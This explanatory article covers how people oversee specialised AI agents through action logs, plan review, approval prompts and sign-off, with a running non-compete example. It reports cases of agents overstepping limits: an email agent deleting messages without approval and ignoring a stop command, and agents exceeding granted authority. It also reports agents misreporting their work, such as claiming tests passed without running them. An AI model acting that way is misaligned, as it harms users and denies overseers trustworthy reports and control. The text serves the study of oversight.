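# Human review of specialised AI agents: how their reasoning and sources are shown, and what that guarantees

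## What a specialised agent does and what a reviewer needs to see

A vertical AI agent is an AI system built for one professional domain, such as legal research or clinical intake. It plans its work, uses software tools and completes multi-step tasks. In business, a "vertical" is a single industry. The agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. *Agentic Systems* (2025), a guide to these products that is promotional in tone, describes models fine-tuned on an industry's specialised knowledge and workflows, with the industry's protocols and guidelines built into how they operate.

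The broader word "agent" has no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 30 widely used products, adopts none and instead selects products by four properties. A product had to operate with little supervision, work towards a broad goal through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, change something in its environment rather than only converse, and handle loosely specified requests across related tasks. The index excludes products limited to one domain, such as legal-analysis agents, so its findings apply to vertical agents only by analogy. The same is true of much of the research on how people supervise agents, because it concerns web and coding agents.

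In law and medicine, a qualified person answers for the result, whatever software helped produce it, hence the interest in keeping a human in the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the phrase broadly, for any approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. A narrower sense matters for professional work, in which a person can direct, correct or approve the system's work before it takes effect. The reviewer is the person who checks the work, usually the professional answerable for the result. The trace is everything the reviewer can see about how the agent worked, including its plan, actions, summaries and reasoning.

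### The working loop

*The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) traces modern agents to ReAct, a method in which a language model writes out some reasoning to plan its next action, then receives the result of that action as feedback. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt, which is all the text the model will work from. The model then either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

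A reviewer needs to know which records come from the model and which come from the software around it. The model only produces text. The software does everything else, so it can keep its own record of tool calls, their inputs and their results, called the action log. The text that the model generates on its way to an answer is its written reasoning, also called chain of thought. In Bolin's worked example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The action log contains the exact command (print the README), the folder in which it ran and the file's contents as returned, linked to the command by an identifier. The reasoning for the same step comes back as a short summary plus a block of encrypted text. A Codex user can therefore inspect exactly what ran, but can read only a summary of the reasoning.

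### One clause, step by step

Suppose a company's in-house lawyer uploads an employment contract and asks a legal agent whether its non-compete clause is enforceable. The clause bars the employee from working for a competitor within fifty miles for a year after leaving. The contract specifies that the law of the employer's home state governs it. The employee works in Los Angeles, which is recorded in the personnel system but not in the contract. The location matters because most US states enforce non-competes of reasonable length and area, while California voids them with a few narrow exceptions, according to the law firm Seyfarth's guide *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

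The agent begins by planning to identify the type of clause, settle which state's law applies, find the statute, look for exceptions and draft a memo. Codex has a dedicated tool for posting and updating such a plan, so the plan can appear in the log like any other tool call. A legal agent could likewise show the lawyer its plan before starting work. The plan may contain an assumption. If the model takes the contract's choice of law at face value, every later step may concern the wrong state, even if each step is done competently. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, recommends tracking the key assumptions an agent made at the start and comparing them with what its tools return. The book's sample code stops the run and escalates once two assumptions are contradicted. A line stating that the memo assumes the home state's law could be the most useful part of the trace for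 the lawyer.

The next step is retrieval. Without it, a language model writes from patterns absorbed in training, which may be out of date or wrong in detail. With retrieval, the software searches a collection of documents, such as a database of statutes and cases. It selects the passages that best match the query, by shared words or by a numerical measure of similar meaning, and adds them to the prompt so that the model can use them as it writes. A trace can show the search terms, the collection, the date and the full list of results, including those the agent never opened, but it cannot show a document that the search missed. A missed exception is a typical silent error, meaning a mistake with no visible sign, because the memo reads just as smoothly without it.

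When the agent reads a document, the retrieved text is added to its prompt, and the useful thing to show a reviewer is that passage in the version the model received. This is harder with long documents because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation grows past a set size, the software replaces it with a shorter list of items, part of which is encrypted. A legal agent that condensed a long case file in this way would draft its memo from the condensed version, so a reviewer who looked at the original file would not be seeing the text the memo was based on.

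The agent may also call other tools, for example to look up the employee's place of work in the personnel system or to check a citator, which reports whether a legal authority is still good law. The log can record the tool's name, the inputs and the output for each call. The reviewer needs this log because they cannot rely on the model's own account of its calls. Mitchell and colleagues list invented tools, incorrect parameters and misrepresented outputs among the known faults of tool use.

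Finally, the model drafts the memo and attaches citations, ideally pinpoint citations, which give the exact page or paragraph within a source. The software can show each claim beside its cited passage. It can also show the written reasoning behind the draft, though this may not reflect what actually produced the answer. The agent's closing message is a poor substitute for any of these. Bolin notes that a coding agent's primary output is often the code it has written or edited, and the message only signals that the work is done. Likewise, if a legal agent rewrote the clause, the lawyer would have to check the edited contract, not just the message about it.

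### Five meanings of "correct"

Suppose the memo concludes that California law applies and the clause is void. A reviewer who asks whether the memo is correct could mean any of five things.

1. The cited source exists. The memo cites California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*, and anyone can look it up.

2. The source supports the claim attached to it, a property known as citation support. Section 16600 voids contracts that restrain a person from a lawful profession, trade or business. It does not penalise the employer. If the memo cited it for a penalty, the citation would be real and the support absent, because that provision sits in California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, under which an employer that enters into a void contract commits a civil violation.

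3. The source is authoritative and current. California's 2005 text of the same chapter is still online, under a banner pointing to a newer version. It lacks the paragraph, in force since January 2024, that requires a broad reading of the ban. The legislature described that paragraph as declaring existing law, so the old text might do little harm here. Reliance on federal law would be worse. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, issued a rule against most non-competes in 2024, and a court struck it down. The FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) removed the rule with effect from 12 February 2026. State law governs again, as Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons 2024 Non-Compete Rule, Signals Priority in Non-Compete Enforcement Actions* points out.

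4. Nothing material is missing. California's chapter has an exception for people who sell a business or their ownership of one. If the employee had sold a company to the employer and joined it as part of the deal, that exception could reverse the answer. A memo that left it out could still be accurate in every citation it did contain.

5. The conclusion follows. Section 16600.5 makes void contracts unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed", which seems to settle the matter for someone in Los Angeles. Yet the law firm review Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law* describes several competing interpretations of that language, and no California appellate court had addressed it when the firm wrote. A memo that promised victory in any court would go further than its sources allow.

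Even a well-argued conclusion about enforceability is partly a forecast, because only a court can finally decide whether a specific contract clause is void. Braun and Matthes (2024), quoted in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), therefore told their annotators to mark a clause as potentially void if they thought a consumer living in Germany could successfully challenge it.

The five properties call for different kinds of checking. Software can confirm that a statute exists, but comparing a claim with its passage takes reading. Finding an omission takes knowledge of what should be there, which a display of the agent's steps does not supply. Coding agents are easier to check because compilers and test suites return a plain pass or fail. Roitman calls such mechanical checks the gold standard, but elsewhere in the same chapter uses that term for a domain expert's review of high-stakes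 decisions. A legal memo has no test suite, so the expert has to do much more of the checking, and findings about how well programmers supervise agents may not apply to lawyers.

### Explanations before language models

Medical AI faced an earlier form of this problem in the 1970s. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infectious diseases, held much of its knowledge as if-then rules acquired from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program asks whether a patient's infection is hospital-acquired and the user types WHY. MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply. Three facts about the organism were already established, and if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence", rated 0.8, that the organism belonged to a particular family of bacteria. The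 user could type WHY again to see the larger goal behind that one, or HOW to learn where a fact had come from. One HOW returned a rule number and its rating, and another returned "You said so" with the number of the question the user had answered. The explanations came from the computation itself, because the program took these replies from its history tree, a record built during the session of every goal, every rule tried and whether the rule had succeeded.

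Even so, Clancey found in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that MYCIN could show a rule but could not justify it. One rule withheld the antibiotic tetracycline from children under eight, but the program did not record the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth. A physician could know exactly which rule MYCIN had applied but could not use the program to judge whether the rule was sound. A language model would not give the physician even that exact knowledge, because its explanation is more generated text and not a record of applied rules. The explanation may be accurate, but nothing in the way it is generated ensures that. The closest modern relative of the history tree is the action log, which records only tool calls and doesn't show how the model got from the retrieved statute to the word "void".

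MYCIN's developers hoped that explanations would let experts repair the program as well as trust it. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective on the project, quotes a 1973 essay by Gorry, who worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT. Gorry wanted a program to show each step of a deduction and the facts it used, so that an expert who spotted a mistake could correct it. In a later survey, 200 physicians ranked high-quality explanation as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. The survey is evidence of what physicians wanted, but it doesn't show how many errors they would have caught.

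Today's reviewer has far more to look at. According to Mitchell and colleagues, supervising an agent means tracking its reasoning, tool choices, inputs, plans and drafts, and people often cannot keep up. They also point to research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The lawyer in the example cannot correct a hidden assumption about governing law, but might also fail to notice it on the fourth screen of a trace, or to see how it affected the conclusion. We therefore need to examine the evidence on logs, reasoning, citations and reviewers to see whether making an agent's work visible makes it correctable.

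## Where a person can direct, stop or correct the agent

A lawyer who spots a mistake in an agent's work can fix it only if the software gives them a way to step in. The software could let the lawyer edit the plan before work starts, answer the agent's questions, approve single actions, take over mid-task, edit a draft, send the agent back to a faulty step, or sign off the result. Early corrections usually take less work. In the non-compete example, correcting the governing law in the plan means changing one line, but correcting it at the end means new research and a new memo.

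Two systems show how these controls work. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files alongside a person. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a set of browser screens for reviewing agents that otherwise run in a terminal, a text-only window for typed commands. Both are general-purpose tools, so the legal applications below are extrapolations.

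### Before the work starts

When a user gives Magentic-UI a task, a lead agent called the Orchestrator asks for clarification if the request seems unclear, then drafts a plan in ordinary language. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the helper agent that will carry it out. The user can rewrite steps, type a comment or ask for a new plan, and the Orchestrator revises the plan in response. Execution begins only after the user presses "Accept". Mozannar and colleagues note that a plan written as a computer program could express more, but they chose plain sentences because users find them easier to understand.

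AgentClick shows the whole plan as a set of cards, each labelled by type of action. The user can edit, reorder or delete cards, or attach a constraint to one. In one walkthrough, the coding agent Claude Code planned the training of an image-recognition model. In the terminal, it asked the user to pick a software framework without showing any of the later steps. In AgentClick, the user could see every step and added two instructions, including one to save a copy of the model every ten rounds of training. The agent then carried out the amended plan. The walkthroughs show that the controls work, but Zhuang and colleagues ran no user study to test whether people catch more errors with them.

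Plan review fails when the plan leaves out the decision that matters. If a legal agent's plan includes the step "find the relevant non-compete statute" but names no state, the lawyer has no choice of state to correct. Plans can also be so short that they leave most decisions for later. The median plan had two steps on three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used. The system may also ignore a person's edits, as a few participants in the Magentic-UI user study found.

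### While the agent works

During a task, the agent may need something that only the user can supply. Magentic-UI treats the user as a member of its team of agents, so the Orchestrator can assign the user a step, such as clarifying the task or solving a CAPTCHA. The user replies in the chat or acts in the browser, and the work continues. The Orchestrator has instructions to try the other agents before it asks the user for help.

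To test the value of this help, Mozannar and colleagues had a second language model play the user and gave it a human-written plan for solving each task. On 162 questions that required browsing, reading files or running code, Magentic-UI completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% with the simulated user. It asked for help in 10% of tasks. Part of the gain came from other help, because the simulated user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. A real user without a written solution plan may also know less.

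If an agent asks questions only after a failure, it won't ask about errors that let it finish the task, which is a serious weakness in professional work. A legal agent can apply the wrong state's law and still complete every step, so its instructions never prompt it to ask where the employee works.

Approving single actions lets a person stop a specific step before it takes effect. In Magentic-UI, the user sees the proposed action and chooses yes or no. Some participants wanted a third option because they agreed with the general direction but wanted something changed. A bigger problem is that the request shows the action but not the reasons for it. A lawyer asked to approve emailing a finished memo to a client can't see from the request whether the agent looked for exceptions to the statute. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls such uninformed confirmations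 "blind approvals" and recommends that each request show what the agent inspected and which options it considered.

An approval step also has to work when the model does not follow instructions. In AgentClick, the agent sends each proposal to a backend, a program that stores it, displays it in the browser and returns the user's decision. The agent gets this procedure from text files of instructions. Any agent that can read and follow these files can use AgentClick without changes to its code, but the protection depends on the model following them.

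SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a widely reported failure from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest messages to delete but not to act until she said so. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and her instruction to wait appears to have been lost when the software condensed the material to fit the model's working memory. The agent then started deleting messages without her approval. Magentic-UI's approval check is part of the software around the agent and examines every action before it runs, so it would still apply if the agent lost track of an instruction.

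Yue also told the agent to stop, but it carried on. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer. A stop button therefore has to halt the running program directly, because a typed "stop" is only more text for the model to process. Magentic-UI lets the user pause the agent at any time, or take control immediately by clicking in its browser. The user can then make the correction, tell the agent what has changed and let it resume.

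A person can take over only if they notice that something is wrong. Tang and colleagues had people supervise a web agent on pages with "dark patterns", deceptive designs such as consent boxes ticked in advance. Supervisors avoided ten of the 16 patterns more often than people working alone did, and two less often. Both groups always avoided the other four. Much of the benefit came from caution, as supervisors often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, even if they hadn't identified the trick. But they tended to look only where the agent was working. One participant said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." A lawyer who follows an agent through the cases it opens could likewise overlook the cases it never opened.

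### After a draft exists

AgentClick's email screen lets the user edit or delete individual paragraphs of a draft, or request a rewrite of them, and the agent sends nothing until the user confirms. If the user gives a reason for a change, the software can save it to a file called MEMORY.md, which the agent consults in later sessions. In one walkthrough, the user asked for a lighter style with emoji in one reply, and the agent used that style in its reply to the next email without being told again. A style that suits one correspondent may not suit the next, but AgentClick reduces this risk by letting users inspect the saved entries and switch them off.

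Editing the text doesn't change the research behind it. A lawyer could change "enforceable" to "void" in the memo's conclusion and leave four paragraphs of the wrong state's law above it. It is better to go back to the step where the agent chose the governing law, change it and rerun everything that followed. *One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this in a system that selects and runs tests of language models. The system pauses to show the user which tests it has chosen and why. If the user revises the request, it repeats the search and selection until the user approves the list. Participants in the Magentic-UI study asked for a similar way to change a completed step and continue from there.

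Rerunning works only if the software saved its state at each step and can identify which later results depended on the faulty one. It also can't undo effects outside the system. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a rollback can restore a code repository while a message the agent sent remains public. If the agent has emailed its memo to the client, the lawyer needs to send a correction as well as a new memo.

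Sign-off is the last control. In Magentic-UI, the user receives the answer, any files and a collapsible record of the actions under each step. They can ask follow-up questions, and a question that requires more work starts a new round of planning. At sign-off, a lawyer either takes responsibility for the memo or sends it back. Any errors that the earlier controls missed are still in the memo. The reviewer also has more to check than at any earlier stage, and little obvious reason to check it if the memo reads well.

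### Corrections that improve the next job

AgentClick's memory file stores one person's preferences, but a correction can also improve reference material that a whole team relies on. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) tried this with eight software engineers who took turns handling faults in an online data service. The engineers used a runbook, a collection of documents that explain how to diagnose and fix known problems.

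When a ticket reporting a problem arrived, an agent searched the runbook and system logs and posted an assessment after a median of 36 seconds. An engineer then dealt with the problem. In the study's second phase, once the ticket had closed, another agent compared the assessment with the actual fix and suggested changes to the runbook. An engineer could turn a suggestion into a change request, which colleagues reviewed as they would a change to code. A law firm could do the same with its research guides. After the non-compete memo, for example, an agent might suggest adding a reminder to check where an employee works before accepting a contract's choice of law.

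The study ran for 17 weeks and covered 232 tickets. The runbook grew from 61,392 to 81,858 words, but its average score on a rough measure of specificity fell slightly, from 0.579 to 0.569. D'Antonio and Xie caution against drawing strong conclusions from that score. The average time to resolve an automated alarm fell to less than a day by the end of the first phase, then varied between about one and nine days in the second. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the agent.

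The number of change requests is more informative, though the study reports it inconsistently. The text gives a total of 28, but the weekly counts add up to 28 for the first phase alone and 49 for both phases. By the weekly counts, the engineers made 28 change requests for 77 tickets before the agent began suggesting edits and 21 for 155 tickets afterwards, so automatic suggestions did not lead to more frequent updates. D'Antonio and Xie say this may be because engineers have less time for documentation when there are more tickets. They concede that their measurements do not prove the system's value, although the engineers praised it and wanted to keep it.

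Review matters more for shared guidance, such as a runbook, than for a single draft, because a bad edit can mislead every later reader and the agent. In one case, the agent suggested checking a log file that did not exist in that context, and a reviewer rejected the change. D'Antonio and Xie conclude that human review kept all incorrect information out of the runbook, but they describe no separate audit of the accepted edits. They also advise against letting an agent read its own feedback directly, because it may reinforce its mistakes.

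### Deciding when to interrupt

A person can pause an agent at any time, but the software has to determine when to interrupt them with a question or a request for approval. One way is to sort actions by whether anyone can undo them. Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action in advance. They label uploading a file as always irreversible, so the user must approve it, and scrolling a page as never irreversible, so it goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button may be either, since a click can open a menu or place an order, so a separate language model judges whether each click needs approval.

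Other systems use tiers of risk. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains how the company's coding agent handles commands in its "auto mode". Narrow rules that the user has set in advance apply first. A classifier model then checks the remaining commands, letting safe ones run and blocking those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic designed it never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user.

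A third basis for interrupting the agent is the model's uncertainty. In the runbook study, the agent had instructions to answer customers' questions only when its confidence was high and to refer the rest to an engineer. This is easy to set up, but it depends on an accurate confidence estimate. A wrong answer about the governing law, for example, would not be referred to a person if the model's confidence was high. In this study the model labelled its own confidence high, medium or low, and D'Antonio and Xie do not report how often its high-confidence answers were right.

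All of these methods approximate a simple comparison of costs. The software should interrupt when

*p × C > K*

where *p* is the probability of an error, *C* is the cost of the error that the interruption would avoid, and *K* is the cost of the interruption itself.

Suppose the legal agent is about to apply the law of the employer's home state. To use invented numbers, there is a 10% chance that this is the wrong law, and redoing the memo would take the lawyer four hours at $300 an hour, or $1,200. Asking where the employee works takes five minutes of the lawyer's time, which costs $25. The expected saving is 0.10 × $1,200 = $120, which is more than $25, so the agent should ask. Asking is worth the cost whenever the chance of error is above about 2%.

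This calculation assumes that the interruption always prevents the error. That is reasonable for a direct question about where someone works, but less so for a request to approve a plan, which the lawyer might approve without reading closely. The share of errors the lawyer catches can matter as much as the probability of an error. If the lawyer would catch only one in five, the expected saving drops to $24, which is less than the interruption costs.

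The inputs are also hard to estimate. Mozannar and colleagues say that they had no ground truth for the right moment to interrupt, so they chose their instructions by trying out the system. In law and medicine, an error may lose a case or injure a patient, and the person harmed is often not the one interrupted, so a firm that counted only its own hours would set the threshold too high.

### Approval fatigue

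The rule above treats each interruption separately, but people get tired of repeated interruptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Some users turn off the prompts. In Anthropic's August 2026 figures, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

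Users who still saw prompts approved 97% of them. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so reviewers seem more likely to push back on a plan than on one command among hundreds. This suggests that they give plans more thought, though plans may also need changing more often.

Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they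 had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting real files. Still, the decline within a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

People did much better in a browser game analysed in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026). Over about 409,000 decisions, the average player caught two-thirds of the dangerous commands. But around 34% of the commands were dangerous, and players knew they were looking for threats. Wauters points out that real threats are rare, and Anthropic's testers saw just one. Some players also did well by refusing nearly everything. Although 35.2% caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. An approval process needs people who can catch threats and let safe commands through, since a lawyer who rejects every step gains little from having an agent.

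These studies concern programmers and volunteers judging computer commands. A physician reading a proposed prescription will know more about the dangers and may be more alert to them. But a physician with a long queue of routine approvals would, like the people in these studies, have to find a rare error among many correct items.

### Which actions can go unreviewed

Even an attentive reviewer could not keep up with every action of a busy agent. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, summarises Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own staff. By August, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to reply. Even non-technical staff would have needed more than half the working week to read everything their agents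 wrote. Fortin writes for a company that sells software for managing agents, but Anthropic's product team makes the same argument. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, calls review of every command a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

The usual view is that people don't need to review everything an agent does. Shi and DiFranzo argue that an agent may not need to pause when it only reads information, but that a person should have the chance to stop an action before it has serious effects that are hard to reverse. They would also put checkpoints where uncertainty is high or where the action affects someone other than the user. Anthropic's position is similar, since it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The disagreement is mostly about the many actions in between that are probably harmless.

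This approach depends on software that enforces the boundary. SmarterArticles reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority that users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. If an agent can move from reading records to changing them without permission, nobody can safely ignore its "read-only" work. Buyers also have difficulty finding out where the boundary lies. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly explained how the agent used tools, but only six clearly explained where the checkpoints were, and only two clearly explained how to recover from a mistake. The systems may have had controls that the documents did not describe.

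Approval rules based on reversibility can also miss errors in professional work. Searching a legal database changes nothing, so a system like Magentic-UI's would allow every search without approval. Yet a search that misses the exception for business sellers can make the memo wrong. A rule about irreversible actions would stop the agent only when it tried to send or file the memo, and the reviewer would then have to find the omission in the finished text. Skipping approval for searches is reasonable only if someone checks what the searches found before anyone relies on it.

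### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, as INNOQ's *Article 14* sets out. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for malfunctions. The *EU AI Act Implementation Guide* quotes further requirements that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

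The article does not require approval of every action, so it leaves room for the selective approach above. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the article's treatment of automation bias, arguing that by focusing on providers, the law does not adequately address design and context as causes. One such cause is the number of prompts a reviewer faces in an hour, which depends partly on how the organisation using the system sets it up.

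Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I.

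## Recording what the agent did

A person has to know what an agent has done before they can stop or correct it. The trace on a reviewer's screen usually mixes the software's action log with two kinds of text from the model. Between calls, the model writes commentary, which includes its plan and remarks such as "Next I'll look for exceptions". When the work ends, it writes a report on what it did and found.

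If an interface mixes all three in one column, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the line "Checked for exceptions" is the software's label for a search that took place or a sentence the model wrote without searching.

### One entry in the log

Suppose the legal agent in the non-compete example opens California's statute. A useful log entry for that call would have five fields, shown here with invented values.

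| Field | Entry | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 March 2026, 14:02:37 | Whether the agent opened the statute before or after it drafted the conclusion |
| Tool | Statute database, "open document" | That the text came from a database and not from the model's training |
| Arguments | California Business and Professions Code, section 16600 | Exactly what the agent asked for |
| Result | Full text of the section, as the database returned it | What the model had in front of it |
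| Document version | Text in force since January 2024 | That the agent did not read the 2005 text |

With entries like this, a lawyer can catch a memo that cites a section the agent never opened. The version field matters because a link to a statute may lead to different text next year.

The entry can't show whether section 16600 was the right provision to open, or why the agent chose it. The reviewer has only the model's written reasoning to explain the choice, and that reasoning has its own problems. One entry can also cover a lot of activity. If the agent runs a program that reads 300 contracts, the log may contain a single command.

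The entry also does not show that the model used what it received. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave language models arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong values. In one trace, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The model used 6 in its next step, with no second calculation or comment on the discrepancy. A reviewer who read only the tool results would have thought the model was working with 5.

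### What closing reports leave out

Many users read little besides the closing report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The logs contained 355,942 tool calls, each with details such as the tool's name, the file path and the command. To compare these calls with the agents' plans and reports, the researchers sorted all three into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands.

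The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both figures are low largely because the reports are much shorter than the logs, as summaries should be. A report that correctly implied four actions out of 59 would score only about 0.13 on the reconstruction test.

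More worryingly, a report that leaves out many actions is almost no sign of trouble. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. For sessions that also had a report, the researchers calculated a "repair" index:

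*repair = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)*

Here *C(report, plan)* is the share of the report's actions that also appear in the plan, in the same order, and *C(report, log)* is the same share for the log. Suppose an agent plans to edit a file and run the tests, but only edits the file. If it then reports doing both, all of the reported actions appear in the plan but only half appear in the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

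The median index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of that correlation follows from how the index is defined. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan must also match the log, so the index can't be above zero. The sessions with the greatest departures are better evidence, because the index could have been above or below zero there, and the reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan. The six types of action are coarse, though, so the measure would miss the difference if a legal agent replaced its planned search for exceptions with a different search.

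One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through test files without running a test. Another reported creating a pull request, a proposed change to shared code, when it had only inspected existing work. The legal equivalent would be "All authorities remain good law" in a session where the agent never used a citator. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces flag any outcome an agent claims if the log contains no action that verifies it.

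The researchers could not establish how common such claims are. A language model judged 35.3% of claims unsupported, but they draw no conclusion from this figure because the model agreed poorly with a person who checked a sample by hand, and its errors usually favoured the agent.

### Which of a reviewer's questions the log can answer

*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) examines which of 11 kinds of information a code reviewer could get from an agent's trajectory, meaning its tool calls, their results and its commentary. An earlier study of 900 review discussions identified seven of these as things reviewers look for. The paper adds four that matter more when an agent wrote the code.

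The trajectory directly provides only provenance, meaning which agent, model and instructions produced the change. It can't supply specialised expertise. For example, a law firm can't use a log to find out which colleague knows California employment law. For most of the other needs, the trajectory contains evidence that the reviewer still has to interpret.

For verification, Estes and colleagues would list each check the agent ran after its last edit, what it covered and how it came out. They would also record whether the check was one of the project's own tests or a script the agent had written, and whether the agent had altered it between runs. Similarly, in legal work, if an agent checks its cases in a citator and then adds another case while rewriting the memo, the earlier check doesn't cover the new case.

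The trajectory can also show which files the agent opened without changing and which search results it never opened. A lawyer could see, for example, that a search returned ten cases and that the agent opened three. The trajectory shows which alternatives the agent tried, as edits it made and then reversed. It contains only the agent's own explanation of why it made a change, which Estes and colleagues would label as such to keep it separate from observed facts.

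Raw trajectories are too long to read during an ordinary review, so Estes and colleagues propose a short summary in which every item cites the step it came from. A program would confirm that the step exists and contains the quoted text. It might not confirm that the step supports the summary's wording, so a misleading summary could still pass. They also point out that someone has to remove secrets before posting the summary, which would be a serious task if the log were full of client documents. They have not yet tested the idea with reviewers, but they plan to measure how often people approve incorrect changes when they see the code changes alone, the raw trajectory or the summary.

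### When software labels the log

Software can also shorten a log by labelling it, for example as "verified". Adeniji and colleagues tested such a label in their calculator experiment. Their program recorded a check whenever the model repeated a calculation. One of the researchers then read 90 traces and judged whether the model had genuinely verified its work.

The program and the researcher agreed on 67 (83%) of the 81 traces where their judgements could be compared. A program that never applied the label would have agreed with the researcher on 75, because the researcher found genuine verification in only six.

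A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says yes. Here *pₒ* is 0.827 and *pₑ* works out at about 0.758, so kappa is 0.29, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The counts imply that the program labelled 16 traces as verified and that the researcher agreed with four of them. Most of the other 12 were not checks at all. In some, for instance, the model was stuck in a loop and repeated the same call.

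Adeniji and colleagues caution that the researcher chose which traces to read partly because of the program's flags, so the sample probably contains too many difficult cases. They add that the researcher could see the program's labels, which would tend to raise agreement, and that ten of the 14 disagreements came from one model.

A follow-up avoided the selection problem by choosing 40 traces at random. Two people judged them without seeing the labels. One person's agreement with the program was 0.28 and the other's was −0.18, while their agreement with each other was only 0.29. Better software would therefore not be enough, because people also disagree about what counts as verification. A narrower label, such as "looked up this case in the citator at 14:10, no negative history found", would leave less to interpret. Adeniji and colleagues recommend showing the evidence for a label beside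 it.

The researchers also found that models rarely rejected or rechecked information they could not work out themselves. In a chemistry task, the software sometimes returned the wrong value from a database of molecular properties. The models used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases where the researchers could tell whether they had, and repeated only two of 718 faulty lookups. The task used five open models, and stronger ones might do better. Still, a lawyer should not count on an agent to detect that a database has returned an outdated statute, since the log would show a successful lookup.

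### Rerunning a calculation

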